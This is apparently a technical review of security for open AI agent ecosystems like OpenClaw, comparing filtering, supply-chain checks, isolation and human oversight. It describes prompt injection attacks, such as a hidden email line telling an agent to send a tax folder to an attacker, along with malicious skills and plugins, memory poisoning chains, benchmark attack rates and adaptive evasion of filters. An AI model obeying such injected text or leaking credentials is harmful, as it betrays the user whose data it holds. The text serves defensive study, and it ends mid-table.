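# Combining defences for open AI agent ecosystems: filtering, supply-chain verification, isolation and human oversight

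## Open agent ecosystems and the four kinds of defence

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives text, requests a tool such as a web search or a shell command, receives the result, and repeats until it has finished the task. An open agent ecosystem consists of these agents and the public registries, extensions, tool servers and everyday content they use, to which outsiders can contribute with little or no prior review. This openness makes the agents useful because a stranger may already have written instructions for the user's task, but it also lets strangers give text and code to a program that can access the user's files and passwords.

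The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and reach through messaging apps. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built the first version as a weekend project in November 2025 (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026, *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*). He called it ClawdBot, then Moltbot, and settled on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists thirty other projects of the same type and attributes the insecurity of the whole class to four properties that are each manageable alone: the agents take in untrusted content, continue tasks without waiting for a person, accept extensions, and often run with access to files, credentials and the operating system.

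### One request, step by step

Suppose a user messages OpenClaw from a phone, asking it to go through this week's email, add any invoices to the user's expenses spreadsheet, and remember which suppliers bill them monthly.

The message first reaches the runtime, the program around the model that loads extensions, passes tool calls, stores memory and keeps logs. OpenClaw's runtime is a process called the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, the Gateway on a regular installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and most chat channels send unknown senders a pairing code. A stranger therefore cannot simply message the agent and give it orders. But anyone the owner admits shares the agent's full authority over its tools, because OpenClaw treats each Gateway as a single trust boundary.

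The Gateway then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at a given step. According to OpenClaw's *Context* page, this includes standing rules, descriptions of the tools, a list of installed skills, certain files from the user's workspace, the conversation so far, attachments, and the results of earlier tool calls. Only labels and position distinguish the user's request from text that somebody else wrote.

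A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that explains to an agent how to do a task. This user installed one for processing invoices some days ago from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. At first, the model's context holds only the skill's name, description and location. The model opens the full instruction file, SKILL.md, when the task seems to require it, so even an unused skill puts a line or two of its author's text in the context.

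Two other kinds of extension may be involved. A plugin, which is third-party code loaded into the runtime itself, could provide the connection to the mailbox. The agent could reach the spreadsheet through a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The server supplies a description of each tool, the model chooses a tool, and the runtime forwards the call and returns the result. Some companies now instead ship a command-line program with a skill that explains it, which works for any agent with a shell, as *@skills* (2026) documents.

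Next the model requests the week's email, and the runtime puts the messages into the context. One comes from an attacker, who has added a line below an ordinary-looking invoice in text too pale for a person to notice. The line instructs any assistant reading the message to send the user's tax folder to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads while doing a legitimate task. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security of OpenClaw Agents* that it works when the agent mistakes external data for instructions. The pairing code gave no protection because the attacker needed only the user's email address and never had to contact the agent.

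The model now produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop* page, the runtime checks the arguments against the tool's schema before executing the call. This check covers only form, so a well-formed request to mail the tax folder to the attacker passes, just like a request to update the spreadsheet. Shell commands run on the same machine as the Gateway unless the owner has turned on sandboxing.

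Finally, the agent writes down which suppliers bill monthly. OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files, and the runtime loads the main one, MEMORY.md, at the start of later sessions. If the model copied the attacker's sentence into that file, the runtime would keep loading it even after the user had deleted the email. Partly for this reason, the runtime tracks where memory came from and does not automatically load any memory file it has recorded as untrusted, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*.

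### Who publishes, who reviews, and whose privileges apply

According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page, anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can upload to ClawHub. The May 2026 documentation gives the minimum age as one week. Beyond that, ClawHub relies on automated checks, reports from signed-in users, and moderators who can hide content and ban accounts. The published rules don't describe any routine human review before a skill becomes available.

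Users do not fill the gap either. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.86% of the registry's listings had neither a star nor a comment on 22 June 2026. A star is weak evidence anyway, because it does not show that anyone read the skill.

An installed item works with the privileges of the person who installs it, regardless of its author's standing. A plugin runs inside the Gateway process, and OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises users to treat it as trusted code. A skill has no privileges of its own, but its instructions steer an agent that has the user's privileges. If the owner configures an access key for a skill, the runtime places the key in the host process for that turn, outside any sandbox. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 readable skills for twelve kinds of privileged capability and found evidence of at least one in 85.06%. Shell execution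 appeared in 58.08% and network access in 57.06%. Their detector matches patterns in text, so these figures measure what skills mention, which may differ from what an agent does with them.

OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them first, but its plugin installer treats ClawHub as a trusted source and omits the warning it shows for a new package from an arbitrary location. The operator must still type the item's name to install a release that ClawHub has marked suspicious. For all other releases, users rely on the registry's checks, and malicious skills have reached the registry. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 of its skills, judged 49 likely malicious.

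### The size of the ecosystem

Weidener and colleagues counted about 5,700 skills on ClawHub in early February 2026. Xiong and Zhang report 33,399 listings on 20 March, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. Of the listings visible in June, 26,229 dated from March, or roughly 850 a day. No small group of moderators could read that many closely. Growth has slowed since the spring, but the backlog remains. Use is more concentrated than supply, with the most popular tenth of skills drawing 46.93% of all downloads, while the median skill had 515 downloads.

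*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) sampled 6,309 listings from 2,392 publishers on ClawHub and a second marketplace, skillsmp, in July and August 2026. At least half of these publishers had a single listing in the sample, and the largest had 266. The dataset *skills 2m* contains 2.12 million skill entries from GitHub up to July 2026, but probably far fewer distinct skills, because people copy them freely between repositories. Large companies also publish skills, and *@skills* counts 138 official ones from Amazon Web Services and 92 from Google. An open registry or repository host can therefore carry a major vendor's work alongside work from a new account.

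### Where the four kinds of defence act

**Context filtering** screens, alters or labels text before it reaches the model. In the example, a filter between the mailbox and the context might delete the hidden sentence or withhold the whole email. OpenClaw wraps external content in markers that label it untrusted. It also removes strings that some self-hosted models would treat as the start of a new speaker's turn, according to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page.

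Before a skill, plugin or other component is installed or updated, **supply-chain verification** checks who published it, whether anyone has altered it since, and what it contains. The invoice skill went through these checks when the user installed it, days before the request. The checks don't cover the attacker's email, because it isn't an installed component.

**Isolation** limits what the agent can reach, whatever the model has read. A sandbox (a restricted environment for running tools) might contain the spreadsheet but not the tax folder. Even if the injected instruction took over the model completely, the agent couldn't reach the tax documents.

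**Human oversight** lets a person set permissions and approve or refuse particular actions. In the example, it applies just before the tool call, when the owner sees a request to send the tax folder to an unfamiliar address. It depends on the owner reading and understanding the request.

| Step in the example | Who may have shaped it | Defences that can act there |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The owner, or anyone the owner has admitted | Human oversight, through the choice of whom to admit |
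| Skill loaded | Any publisher on the registry | Supply-chain verification, at installation or update |
| Email read | Anyone who knows the address | Context filtering |
| Tool call | The model, influenced by everything in the context | Isolation and human oversight |
| Memory written and reloaded | The model, possibly copying from the email | Isolation on writing, context filtering on reloading |

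The four defences roughly match the four properties that Li and colleagues identify. Filtering addresses untrusted content, verification extensions, isolation privileged access, and oversight autonomy. Because the danger comes from the combination of these properties, a defence against only one of them still lets an attacker exploit the others.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means placing several protections between an attacker and a goal, so that the attacker does not succeed just because one fails. Its background in computing includes *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder that set out eight design principles. One of them, separation of privilege, is close to the same idea. Its reasoning is that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys and no single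 accident or deception opens it.

Two of the other principles recur throughout the design of agent defences. One is least privilege, which requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. An agent can read email without being able to send files, so OpenClaw's maintainers suggest giving untrusted mail to a separate reader agent with few or no tools, which passes a summary to the main agent. Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because it assumes the job is known in advance. A conventional program's job is fixed when somebody writes it, but an agent's job is set by the user's request and changes as the work proceeds. Owners tend to grant enough access for anything they might ask, which is far more than any one request needs.

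Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. In an agent, the natural place to check is where the runtime receives a tool call, and OpenClaw lets operators attach rules there that block a call. But a plugin already inside the Gateway process can open a file without making a tool call. Similarly, the runtime may receive only the command that starts a script bundled with a skill, not the operations that follow. Mediation is complete only if a lower layer, such as the sandbox, also controls what running code can access.

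### Layers, stacks and lists of products

A layer is a defence that applies at one point in the agent's operation, such as installation, reading, acting or approval. A stack is a set of layers deployed together in a stated order. An organisation that buys a skill scanner, an injection detector and a sandbox from three suppliers has three layers, but whether they usefully count as a stack depends on how they work together.

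One test is whether the defences share information. Suppose the scanner marks the invoice skill as suspicious, and a week later the owner sees a prompt asking permission to run a command. The owner can make a better decision if the prompt shows that the command came from a flagged skill than if it shows only the command. OpenClaw shares information in this way when it handles memory, because whether the runtime loads a file depends on a record made when the file was written.

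The other test is whether the layers are based on a common threat model, an explicit account of who the attacker is, what the attacker controls and what the attacker wants. The scanner's designers may have assumed a malicious publisher, and the sandbox's designers may have assumed code trying to break out onto the host. Both products could work as advertised while the agent sends the tax folder through its permitted email tool, because neither supplier planned for that attacker. The buyer would find the gap only by first listing the threats and assigning each to a layer. Xiong and Zhang warn against a related shortcut, merging the results of different checks into one trust score. A complete publisher record, a clean scan and a restrictive host policy provide evidence of different things, so a good result on one cannot make up for a missing result on another.

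### Measuring a defence

Researchers judge agent defences mainly by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attackers achieve their goal. Benign utility is the share of runs without an attack in which the agent completes the user's task. A tester might run the invoice request 100 times with the malicious email in the mailbox and 100 times without it. If the tax folder leaves the machine in 30 of the attacked runs and the invoices reach the spreadsheet in 90 of the others, the attack success rate is 30% and benign utility is 90%.

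Neither attack success rate nor benign utility means much alone. An agent that does nothing has a perfect attack success rate of 0%, but its benign utility is also 0%. Real defences can move towards this result unintentionally. For example, a filter that discards every email with an attachment would stop many attacks, but also most invoices. An undefended agent has high utility but nothing to stop an attacker. A defence is worth having if it lowers attack success rate a good deal and benign utility only a little, in tests on the same agent and the same tasks.

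The attack success rate also depends on what the testers count as success and how hard the attackers try. OpenClaw's maintainers cite a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, which found rates of 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The organisers counted an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so a theft that the agent reported would not have counted. Even a 0.5% rate is a serious risk when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The maintainers add that published success rates have exceeded 80% against state-of-the-art defences once the attackers adapted to them.

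## Coverage: which defences stop which attacks

An attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers run. A scanner that catches nine in ten malicious skills scores well when tested on malicious skills but poorly when tested on hostile emails. Anyone judging a stack therefore needs to know each defence's coverage, meaning which types of attack it can stop, as well as how often it stops them.

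### The argument against a single layer

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, counts seven boundaries at which trust can fail: between user and agent, outside content and agent, plan and execution, agent and tool, runtime and host machine, memory and later sessions, and between the supply chain and the organisation that installs from it. An attacker needs only one of these. The malicious invoice crossed the boundary between outside content and agent, while a poisoned skill arrives through the supply chain, so its publisher does not need to send an email.

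The next premise is that a defence can act only on what passes the point where it sits. Chu (2026) formalises this in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which divides an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, reasoning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem, and governance. Each layer i has a set Rᵢ of the material used to attack it, such as model weights, stored memories or tool results, and Chu assumes that these sets do not overlap. A "pure" defence has a signal that depends only on material in Rᵢ. If an attack's payload lies entirely in another layer's set, Rⱼ, the defence receives the same inputs with or without the attack, so it adds nothing to the chance of detection.

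So every pure defence leaves some attacks untouched, and an attacker who knows which defence is in place will pick one of those. This is true almost by definition given the assumptions, but real attacks and defences may not be so neatly separated. Chu argues that most deployed defences do read from only one layer, but attacks often move between layers. The instruction in the invoice email entered as a tool result but had to become a tool call to do any damage. A check on outgoing mail could catch the tax folder regardless of how the instruction got in. If every attack had to pass through one such point, a good enough defence there would suffice.

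Two kinds of attack cast doubt on whether such a point exists. A malicious plugin can read passwords without making a tool call. Other attacks produce an action that looks normal from the outside. For example, an agent following instructions in a hidden footer may report a rejected application as accepted, which sends nothing that an output check would recognise as stolen. Only tests across many kinds of attack can show how much these cases matter.

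### How SafeClawArena works

The most detailed test of this kind is SafeClawArena, a benchmark that Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, published in June. It has 406 attack tasks of 24 types, which fall on four surfaces:

- **Skills and plugins** (100 tasks, 5 types). The attacker publishes a skill whose text, bundled script or bundled plugin does the harm.
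- **Persistent state** (60 tasks, 4 types). Hostile text or exposed passwords end up in the agent's memory, or a skill changes the runtime's settings.
- **Data flow** (146 tasks, 10 types). Credentials escape through a message, a log, a shared workspace or some other channel, often because an honest user made an ordinary request.
- **Indirect prompt injection** (100 tasks, 5 types). A document that the user asks the agent to read changes a decision, an action, the target of an action, a conditional step or the limits of the job.

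Each task runs the real agent software in a fresh container, with simulated Google services. The testers plant fake credentials, each ending in a random six-character string, in the workspace. A synthetic user then makes a request. Afterwards a program searches nine channels for those strings: the agent's reply, outbound messages, calls to the simulated Google services, memory, the runtime's log, its configuration, workspace files, webhook payloads and the output of scheduled jobs. A match in an unauthorized channel proves a leak, so the test doesn't need a language model to judge the result.

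Looking for leaked strings cannot detect every kind of attack, so the testers use further checks for the other surfaces. For memory, they test whether the planted text survives a restart and whether it changes the agent's behaviour in a later conversation. For injection, they compare what the agent did with what the user asked for. The restart test is an advance, since Chu found that none of ten earlier agent-security benchmarks tested attacks that carry over between sessions.

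Niu and colleagues ran the tasks on three platforms: OpenClaw, the reference; NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version, which runs the Gateway and the tools under separate user accounts; and SeClaw, a derivative of OpenClaw with added security. They tested each with GPT-5.1-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have superseded all five, so the absolute success rates are dated, but the comparisons between platforms and surfaces should remain valid for longer.

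### Coverage on paper

Niu and colleagues also define eleven defences and mark which of the 24 attack types each would block if it worked as intended. The table summarises their matrix. Its last column shows how much attack success changed between OpenClaw and SeClaw, in percentage points, on the attack types each defence covers, averaged over the five models.

| Defence | What it does | Attack types covered | Measured change |
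|---|---|---|---|
| Skill signing | Verifies the publisher cryptographically | Skills and plugins: 5 of 5 | Absent from SeClaw |
| Skill sandbox | Confines a skill to resources it declared in advance | Skills and plugins: 5 of 5 | No separate figure |
| Skill privilege audit | Checks each operation against a list of permissions | Skills and plugins: 3 of 5 | −28 |
| Skill content audit | Scans text and code before use | Skills and plugins: 2 of 5 | −66 |
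| Memory integrity | Detects unauthorized edits to memory files | Persistent state: 3 of 4 | −1 |
| Configuration lock | Stops the agent from editing the runtime's settings | Persistent state: 1 of 4 | Absent from SeClaw |
| Output leakage detection | Looks for credentials in everything the agent emits | Data flow: 10 of 10 | −12 |
| Task context isolation | Clears or divides the context between unrelated tasks | Data flow: 2 of 10 | −14 |
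| Credential vault | Gives the model a placeholder instead of the real password | Data flow: 9 of 10 | Absent from SeClaw |
| Input sanitization | Strips embedded instructions from content | Injection: 3 of 5 | −6 |
| Action authorization | Requires every action to trace back to the user's request | Injection: 5 of 5 | −9 |

Output leakage detection is the broadest defence, covering 10 of the 24 attack types. Covering all 24 requires at least five defences: skill signing or sandboxing (5 types), memory integrity (3), the configuration lock (1), output leakage detection (10) and action authorization (5).

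Those numbers add up to 24, so the five-defence set covers each type exactly once. Deploying all eleven would add a second or third defence for 17 types, but the other seven would still have only one: the three memory attacks, configuration tampering, leaks through the runtime's log, and the injections that change an action's target or a conditional step.

The eleven defences also map unevenly onto the four kinds introduced earlier. Signing and content audits are supply-chain verification and cover five attack types. The sandbox, privilege audit, configuration lock, context isolation and vault are isolation and cover 15. Input sanitization is the only context filter and covers three. Together these three kinds cover 18 types, because verification and isolation overlap on skills and plugins. The remaining six types depend on memory integrity, output leakage detection or action authorization,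 which don't fit neatly under any of the three kinds. The catalogue doesn't include human approval, so the matrix doesn't show which attacks an attentive owner would catch.

### Coverage in practice

In the benchmark, malicious plugins succeeded in 100% of cases on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whatever the model, and in none on SeClaw, because SeClaw does not load plugins bundled with skills. The plugin copies the credentials when the runtime starts, before the model receives any input, so a more cautious model makes no difference. This is an example of Chu's proposition, where the defence that receives no input is the model's own caution.

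A better model can do worse against attacks whose success depends on the model's behaviour. One attack type hides credential-stealing code in a helper script that the user asks the agent to run. On NemoClaw, this attack succeeded in about 80% of tasks with Opus 4.6 and 40% with GPT-5.4. Niu and colleagues attribute the difference to Opus following instructions more faithfully, including the instruction to run the script.

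Most of the measured changes in the table are far smaller than you would expect from the matrix. Input sanitization nominally covers three injection types, but the drop recorded with it is only 6 points, and the drop recorded with memory integrity is 1 point. The 66-point drop listed beside the content audit comes mainly from the missing plugin loader.

These figures don't isolate the effect of each defence, because Niu and colleagues compared whole platforms and sorted the results by attack type, rather than building the eleven defences and testing them one at a time. SeClaw differs from OpenClaw in many ways, and the figures for output leakage detection and context isolation are partly based on the same tasks. The 1-point average for memory also combines large changes in opposite directions. On the persistent-state surface, successful attacks against GPT-5.4 fell from 46 of 60 to 18, while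 those against Opus 4.6 rose from 6 to 19. Only ten of the 60 tasks concern configuration, so memory attacks must account for most of both changes.

Another reason to expect little from an integrity check is that it detects only edits that bypass the agent. In two of the three memory attack types, the agent writes the harmful entry itself, either while summarising a hostile document or because the user asked it to save its findings, so the entry looks like a normal update. The matrix's rating for integrity checks against memory attacks is therefore probably too high.

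Cruder protection stops more attacks but restricts the agent more. *Your Agent, Their Asset* tested 12 attack scenarios on a live OpenClaw installation with four models. A file-protection mechanism blocked 97% of malicious injections, but it also blocked legitimate updates, so the agent was safer largely because it could no longer learn. Under the strongest of the three other defences tested, attacks aimed at the agent's capabilities still succeeded 63.8% of the time.

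### The same hardening with five models

SeClaw comes closest to a full stack of any system in the benchmark, with partial versions of eight of the eleven defences. With GPT-5.4, it cut overall attack success from 69.7% to 21.9% and lowered it on every attack surface. The largest drop was on data flow, from 67.8% to 14.4%. Niu and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 leaked credentials in free-form messages on OpenClaw, and that SeClaw replaces those messages with structured tool calls.

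With Gemini-3.1-Pro, by contrast, overall success barely moved, from 50.2% to 49.8%, and injection success rose from 58% to 71%. The proposed explanation is again the structured calls. On OpenClaw, Gemini had usually left passwords out of its messages, whereas on SeClaw it put the real credential in the notification tool's message field. This is plausible for leaks, but only one of the five injection types involves credentials. The others flip a decision or redirect an action, and the message field does not explain why those would become easier. A gap of 13 tasks in 100 could just about be chance, although injection success also rose by 6 points for both Gemini-3-Flash and Opus 4.6.

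Part of SeClaw's gain comes from lacking features that some attacks target. The 20 plugin tasks cannot work on it, and neither can six of the ten configuration attacks, which target settings it does not have. Leaving out these 26 tasks gives a fairer comparison of the remaining defences. The ranges below cover every possible number of successes on OpenClaw for those six configuration attacks, from none to all six.

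| Model | OpenClaw, all 406 tasks | SeClaw, all 406 tasks | OpenClaw, 380 tasks | SeClaw, 380 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 29.6% | 65.0–66.6% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 21.9% | 67.6–69.2% | 23.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 58.4% | 52.2% | 55.5–57.1% | 55.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50.2% | 49.8% | 46.8–48.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.9% | 16.6–18.2% | 22.4% |

The features missing from SeClaw explain little of the two GPT models' improvement on that platform. Successful attacks on GPT-5.4 fell by 194 on SeClaw, and the missing features account for at most 26 of that reduction. They explain essentially all of Gemini-3-Flash's improvement. Gemini-3.1-Pro and Opus 4.6 did worse on SeClaw in the tasks that both platforms could run. Success rates count small and large leaks equally, however. On data flow, attacks on Opus succeeded more often under SeClaw (17.1%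 against 8.2%), but its severity-weighted score improved from 0.67 to 0.94.

A defence's coverage therefore depends on the combination of platform and model, as newer tests also suggest. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer (2026)* tested one malicious skill with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on three agents. The model refused every time on Hermes, but the attack succeeded in 90% and 95% of runs on the other two. The testers chose this combination because it showed the widest gap, so it is an extreme case. They suspect that Hermes benefits from a label it attaches to messages from other agents.

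Results also depend heavily on which surfaces a test includes. *AutoRedClaw (2026)* reports that at most 1% of attacks succeed against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks for agents that use tools. On its own benchmark, built for agents like OpenClaw, 65% of attacks on OpenAI's coding agent Codex succeeded. A near-perfect score on the older tests is evidence of resistance to the attacks in those tests, but little evidence of resistance to attacks through skills or memory.

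### An attack through skill, memory and outbound call

The attacks described so far mostly target one surface. Xu and Chen (2026) argue in their April review, *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, that attacks that pass from one surface to the next are more dangerous. They divide an agent into four layers: context and instructions, tools and actions, stored state, and the ecosystem with its automation. In such an attack, hostile text enters through the context, triggers an action, changes the stored state, and spreads through scheduled jobs or connected services. Stored text can then return to the context and start the cycle again.

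Xu and Chen give an example that uses documented features of OpenClaw. They present it as plausible but did not run it. An attacker hides an instruction in a workspace file, which the runtime adds to the context. The model then runs a shell command with arguments influenced by the attacker, and the command writes more hostile text into the workspace. Later sessions load that text, and a scheduled job repeats the behaviour with nobody watching. A list of permitted tools doesn't stop this, because the shell is a permitted tool and the list doesn't check whether the arguments serve the user's request. A limit on how often scheduled jobs run doesn't stop it either, because it doesn't restrict what the jobs do.

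SafeClawArena tests a similar "compound attack" with 13 tasks. A skill writes a directive into the agent's memory. A later user request reactivates the directive, and the agent then sends credentials in an outbound call. Niu and colleagues say that no single defence stops this attack, whether it blocks the skill, cleans the memory or filters outbound calls, because each step looks innocent on its own. However, their matrix lists both output leakage detection and the credential vault as covering the attack.

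The two claims are compatible because what Niu and colleagues say about the chain holds for defences that judge whether something looks malicious, but not for those that enforce a rule about the data. A skill scanner checks an instruction to record a preference, a memory filter checks a note about how to display settings, and a filter for suspicious outbound calls checks what looks like a routine report. None of these fragments contains enough information to infer hostile intent. Leakage detection and the vault don't need to infer intent, because leakage detection searches the outgoing text for a password and the vault ensures that the model only ever holds a placeholder.

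An attack that needs three steps should be easier to stop than a single-step attack, because blocking any one step is enough. A sandbox that refused the skill's write to memory would stop the attack at the first step. The matrix leaves the cell for this attack and the sandbox blank because it lists the attack under data flow and the sandbox under skills.

Both listed defences have limits. SeClaw's partial version of leakage detection accompanies a 12-point drop in data-flow attacks, far short of full coverage. The benchmark's targets are credentials, which, unlike the tax folder in the earlier example, have recognisable formats and fit in a vault. The same chain could send the folder out through a permitted email tool, and stopping that would require a rule about which files may go to which addresses.

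*CoSA (2026)* measures how well a check on the final action works when harm arises across several skills. In 360 attacked runs with a defence in place, the agent attempted a risky action in 139. The defence blocked 115 of those and missed 24. The overall attack success rate was therefore 6.7%, the product of how often a risky action arose (139/360, or 38.6%) and how often the defence missed one (24/139, or 17.3%). Data leakage had the highest remaining rate, 11.67%, because risky actions were more frequent there and the defence caught a smaller share of them. Even a good final check can leave a sizeable risk if earlier layers let too much through, and *CoSA* concludes that a remedy has to limit how influence spreads between skills as well as check the last step.

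### How far the matrix supports the argument

Niu and colleagues assign each defence in the matrix to one surface and mark all the other surfaces as out of scope. The finding that no defence covers more than one surface therefore follows from how they classified the defences, which is an objection to using the matrix as evidence. They describe the analysis as structural and leave tests of individual defences to later work.

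Relaxing the rule does not change the outcome, even for output leakage detection, the best candidate for wider coverage. Many attacks on other surfaces also end with a password in the agent's output, so on a generous reading its coverage would rise from 10 types to 17. The seven additions are three attacks through a skill's instructions, the three memory attacks, and the injection that makes the agent include credentials in a reply. It would still miss malicious plugins and bundled scripts, whose code can send data out without the agent, as well as configuration tampering and the four injection types that redirect an action or decision without exposing a credential.

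A single measure can block one attack route completely, but that doesn't justify relying on a single layer of defence. SeClaw's refusal to load bundled plugins cut one attack's success rate from 100% to zero, which no combination of detectors in the benchmark achieved. This is a strong argument for removing features that an owner doesn't need. However, the measure stopped only one type of attack out of 24, and users lost that way of extending the agent. Blocking every route this way would mean giving up skills, memory, outbound messages and the reading of outside documents, leaving the agent able to do very little.

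A single product can also act at several points. *APEX (2026)* places one defence at several of an agent's execution boundaries and compares it with 13 others, most of them built for one kind of threat. For one of its three pairs of benchmarks, it reports a 0% attack success rate on both while the agent remained useful. If results like this hold up, a buyer may need fewer products. The argument against a single layer would still stand, because it concerns the number of points where the agent is checked, and *APEX* checks it at several.

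### Where published defences are missing

Other reviews have drawn coverage grids for the whole research literature. Chu's grid divides attacks by the seven layers and by four time spans: immediate, within a session, across sessions, and unbounded, where an attack lies dormant or builds up. Seven of the 28 cells contain no defence. Two of these are in the ecosystem layer and cover malicious components that take effect in a later session or wait for a trigger. For a skill registry, these are the most important gaps, because a check at installation may find nothing wrong with a component that behaves well at first.

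Chu states that three of the seven empty cells contain documented attacks, but that looks too low. The survey's table lists papers in six of the seven, and its text places a study of hidden triggers in model weights in a cell outside those three. Chu sorted all the papers alone and warns that any cell's count could be off by at least one paper in either direction. Chu treats the grid as an upper limit on actual coverage because it records claimed coverage.

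Chen and colleagues assess twelve defence systems against ten properties that a production platform should have. Counting partial coverage, eleven control tool use and six separate untrusted input. Two confine running code, one addresses component provenance, and none protects memory integrity. They conclude that most systems improve only one point in the stack.

The two grids give different results for memory because they count different things. Chu finds at least one defence for every time span in the memory layer, but includes specialised proposals, such as a system that requires several sources to agree before the agent stores a claim. Chen and colleagues ask whether each defence system protects memory as part of its design. Methods for protecting memory exist, but the systems that people might deploy do not include them.

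Research follows the same pattern. Of the 19 representative studies that Xu and Chen compare, 13 concern context or tools, two concern stored state and two concern the ecosystem. Only two of the 19 propose a full defence. An organisation that builds its defences from published work will therefore find many ways to screen text and control tool calls, but few ways to protect what the agent installs or remembers.

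## Context filtering: screening what the model reads

Screening text is the most studied way to protect an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defensive work focuses on injection attacks. Context filtering takes four forms, which differ in what the model ends up reading. The invoice email with the hidden line about the tax folder illustrates these differences.

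**Detecting and blocking.** A detector is a separate classifier, often a small language model, that scores incoming text as safe or unsafe. Developers train it on ordinary text mixed with known attacks. If the detector scores the invoice email as unsafe, the runtime withholds the email from the model. The tax folder then stays where it is, but the agent also can't add the invoice to the spreadsheet.

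**Marking** leaves the whole email in the context and adds signals about how to treat it. *AttriGuard* (2026) classes this as a prompting defence. Spotlighting puts delimiters around tool results so that the model can tell them from instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result. The model still reads the line about the tax folder, and only its training keeps it from complying.

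**Rewriting or extracting.** The agent reads a new text instead of the email. A helper model might copy the supplier, amount and due date into fixed fields, which leave no room for an instruction about the tax folder. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) includes a looser version. The helper receives the content and the tool call it would trigger, and must reproduce the text without the words that trigger the call. The agent loses anything the helper removes by mistake.

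**Removing command-like passages.** This form of filtering deletes the suspect words and keeps the rest. *CommandSans* (2025) labels each token (a word or part of one) according to whether it belongs to an instruction aimed at an AI, and deletes those that do. In one of its training examples, an email asks a person to make a payment and then tells that person's email assistant to send bank statements to a stranger. Only the second request is labelled as an instruction to an AI. In the invoice email, the filter should therefore keep "please pay within 30 days" and delete the hidden line. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of a model, and replaces text that addresses the agent about its task with a placeholder.

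### Why instructions and data are hard to separate

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that prompt injection may never have a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and a poorly written website inserts it into a query, where it runs. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the query's own commands separate from the typed values, so the database never executes a value. A language model, by contrast, receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts the next token. Detectors, markers and training all try to add a distinction between the two that the underlying technology lacks.

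David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix this flaw in conventional software, but with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and limit the damage.

Even a perfect boundary would leave a problem, because users often want the agent to act on what outsiders write. An agent told to pay this week's invoices has to take amounts and deadlines from other people's emails. Whether a sentence is an attack depends on the task. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of emails that differ in a single clause. One email in each pair includes a claim that the assistant already has authorization, for example under company policy, and the other does not. The agent should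 reply to both emails if the user asked it to confirm receipt, and to neither if the user asked only for a summary.

Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were unlikely to do well because the emails contained none of the usual override phrases and the detectors weren't given the user's request. Any detector that is given only incoming text also lacks that request.

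Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that a better detector cannot fully remove the difficulty. Suppose an email says that the department head has approved a refund. The claim may be true or an attacker may have invented it, and no check available to the agent can distinguish the two cases. The agent must then act with the same probability p in both. It carries out a share p of the attacks and blocks a share 1 − p of the legitimate requests, so reducing one error increases the other. The proof doesn't establish how often such cases occur. An agent that could ask the department head could tell these two apart, so the size of the problem depends on what the agent can verify.

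### Single filters under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output). Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

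They tested the filters on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. For each one, an attacking language model wrote injections and revised them based on the agent's responses, with up to 800 tries. The attacker was also given each detector's confidence score. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is a standard AgentDojo template, and the median covers only scenarios in which the attacker succeeded.

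| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries to first success | Benign utility |
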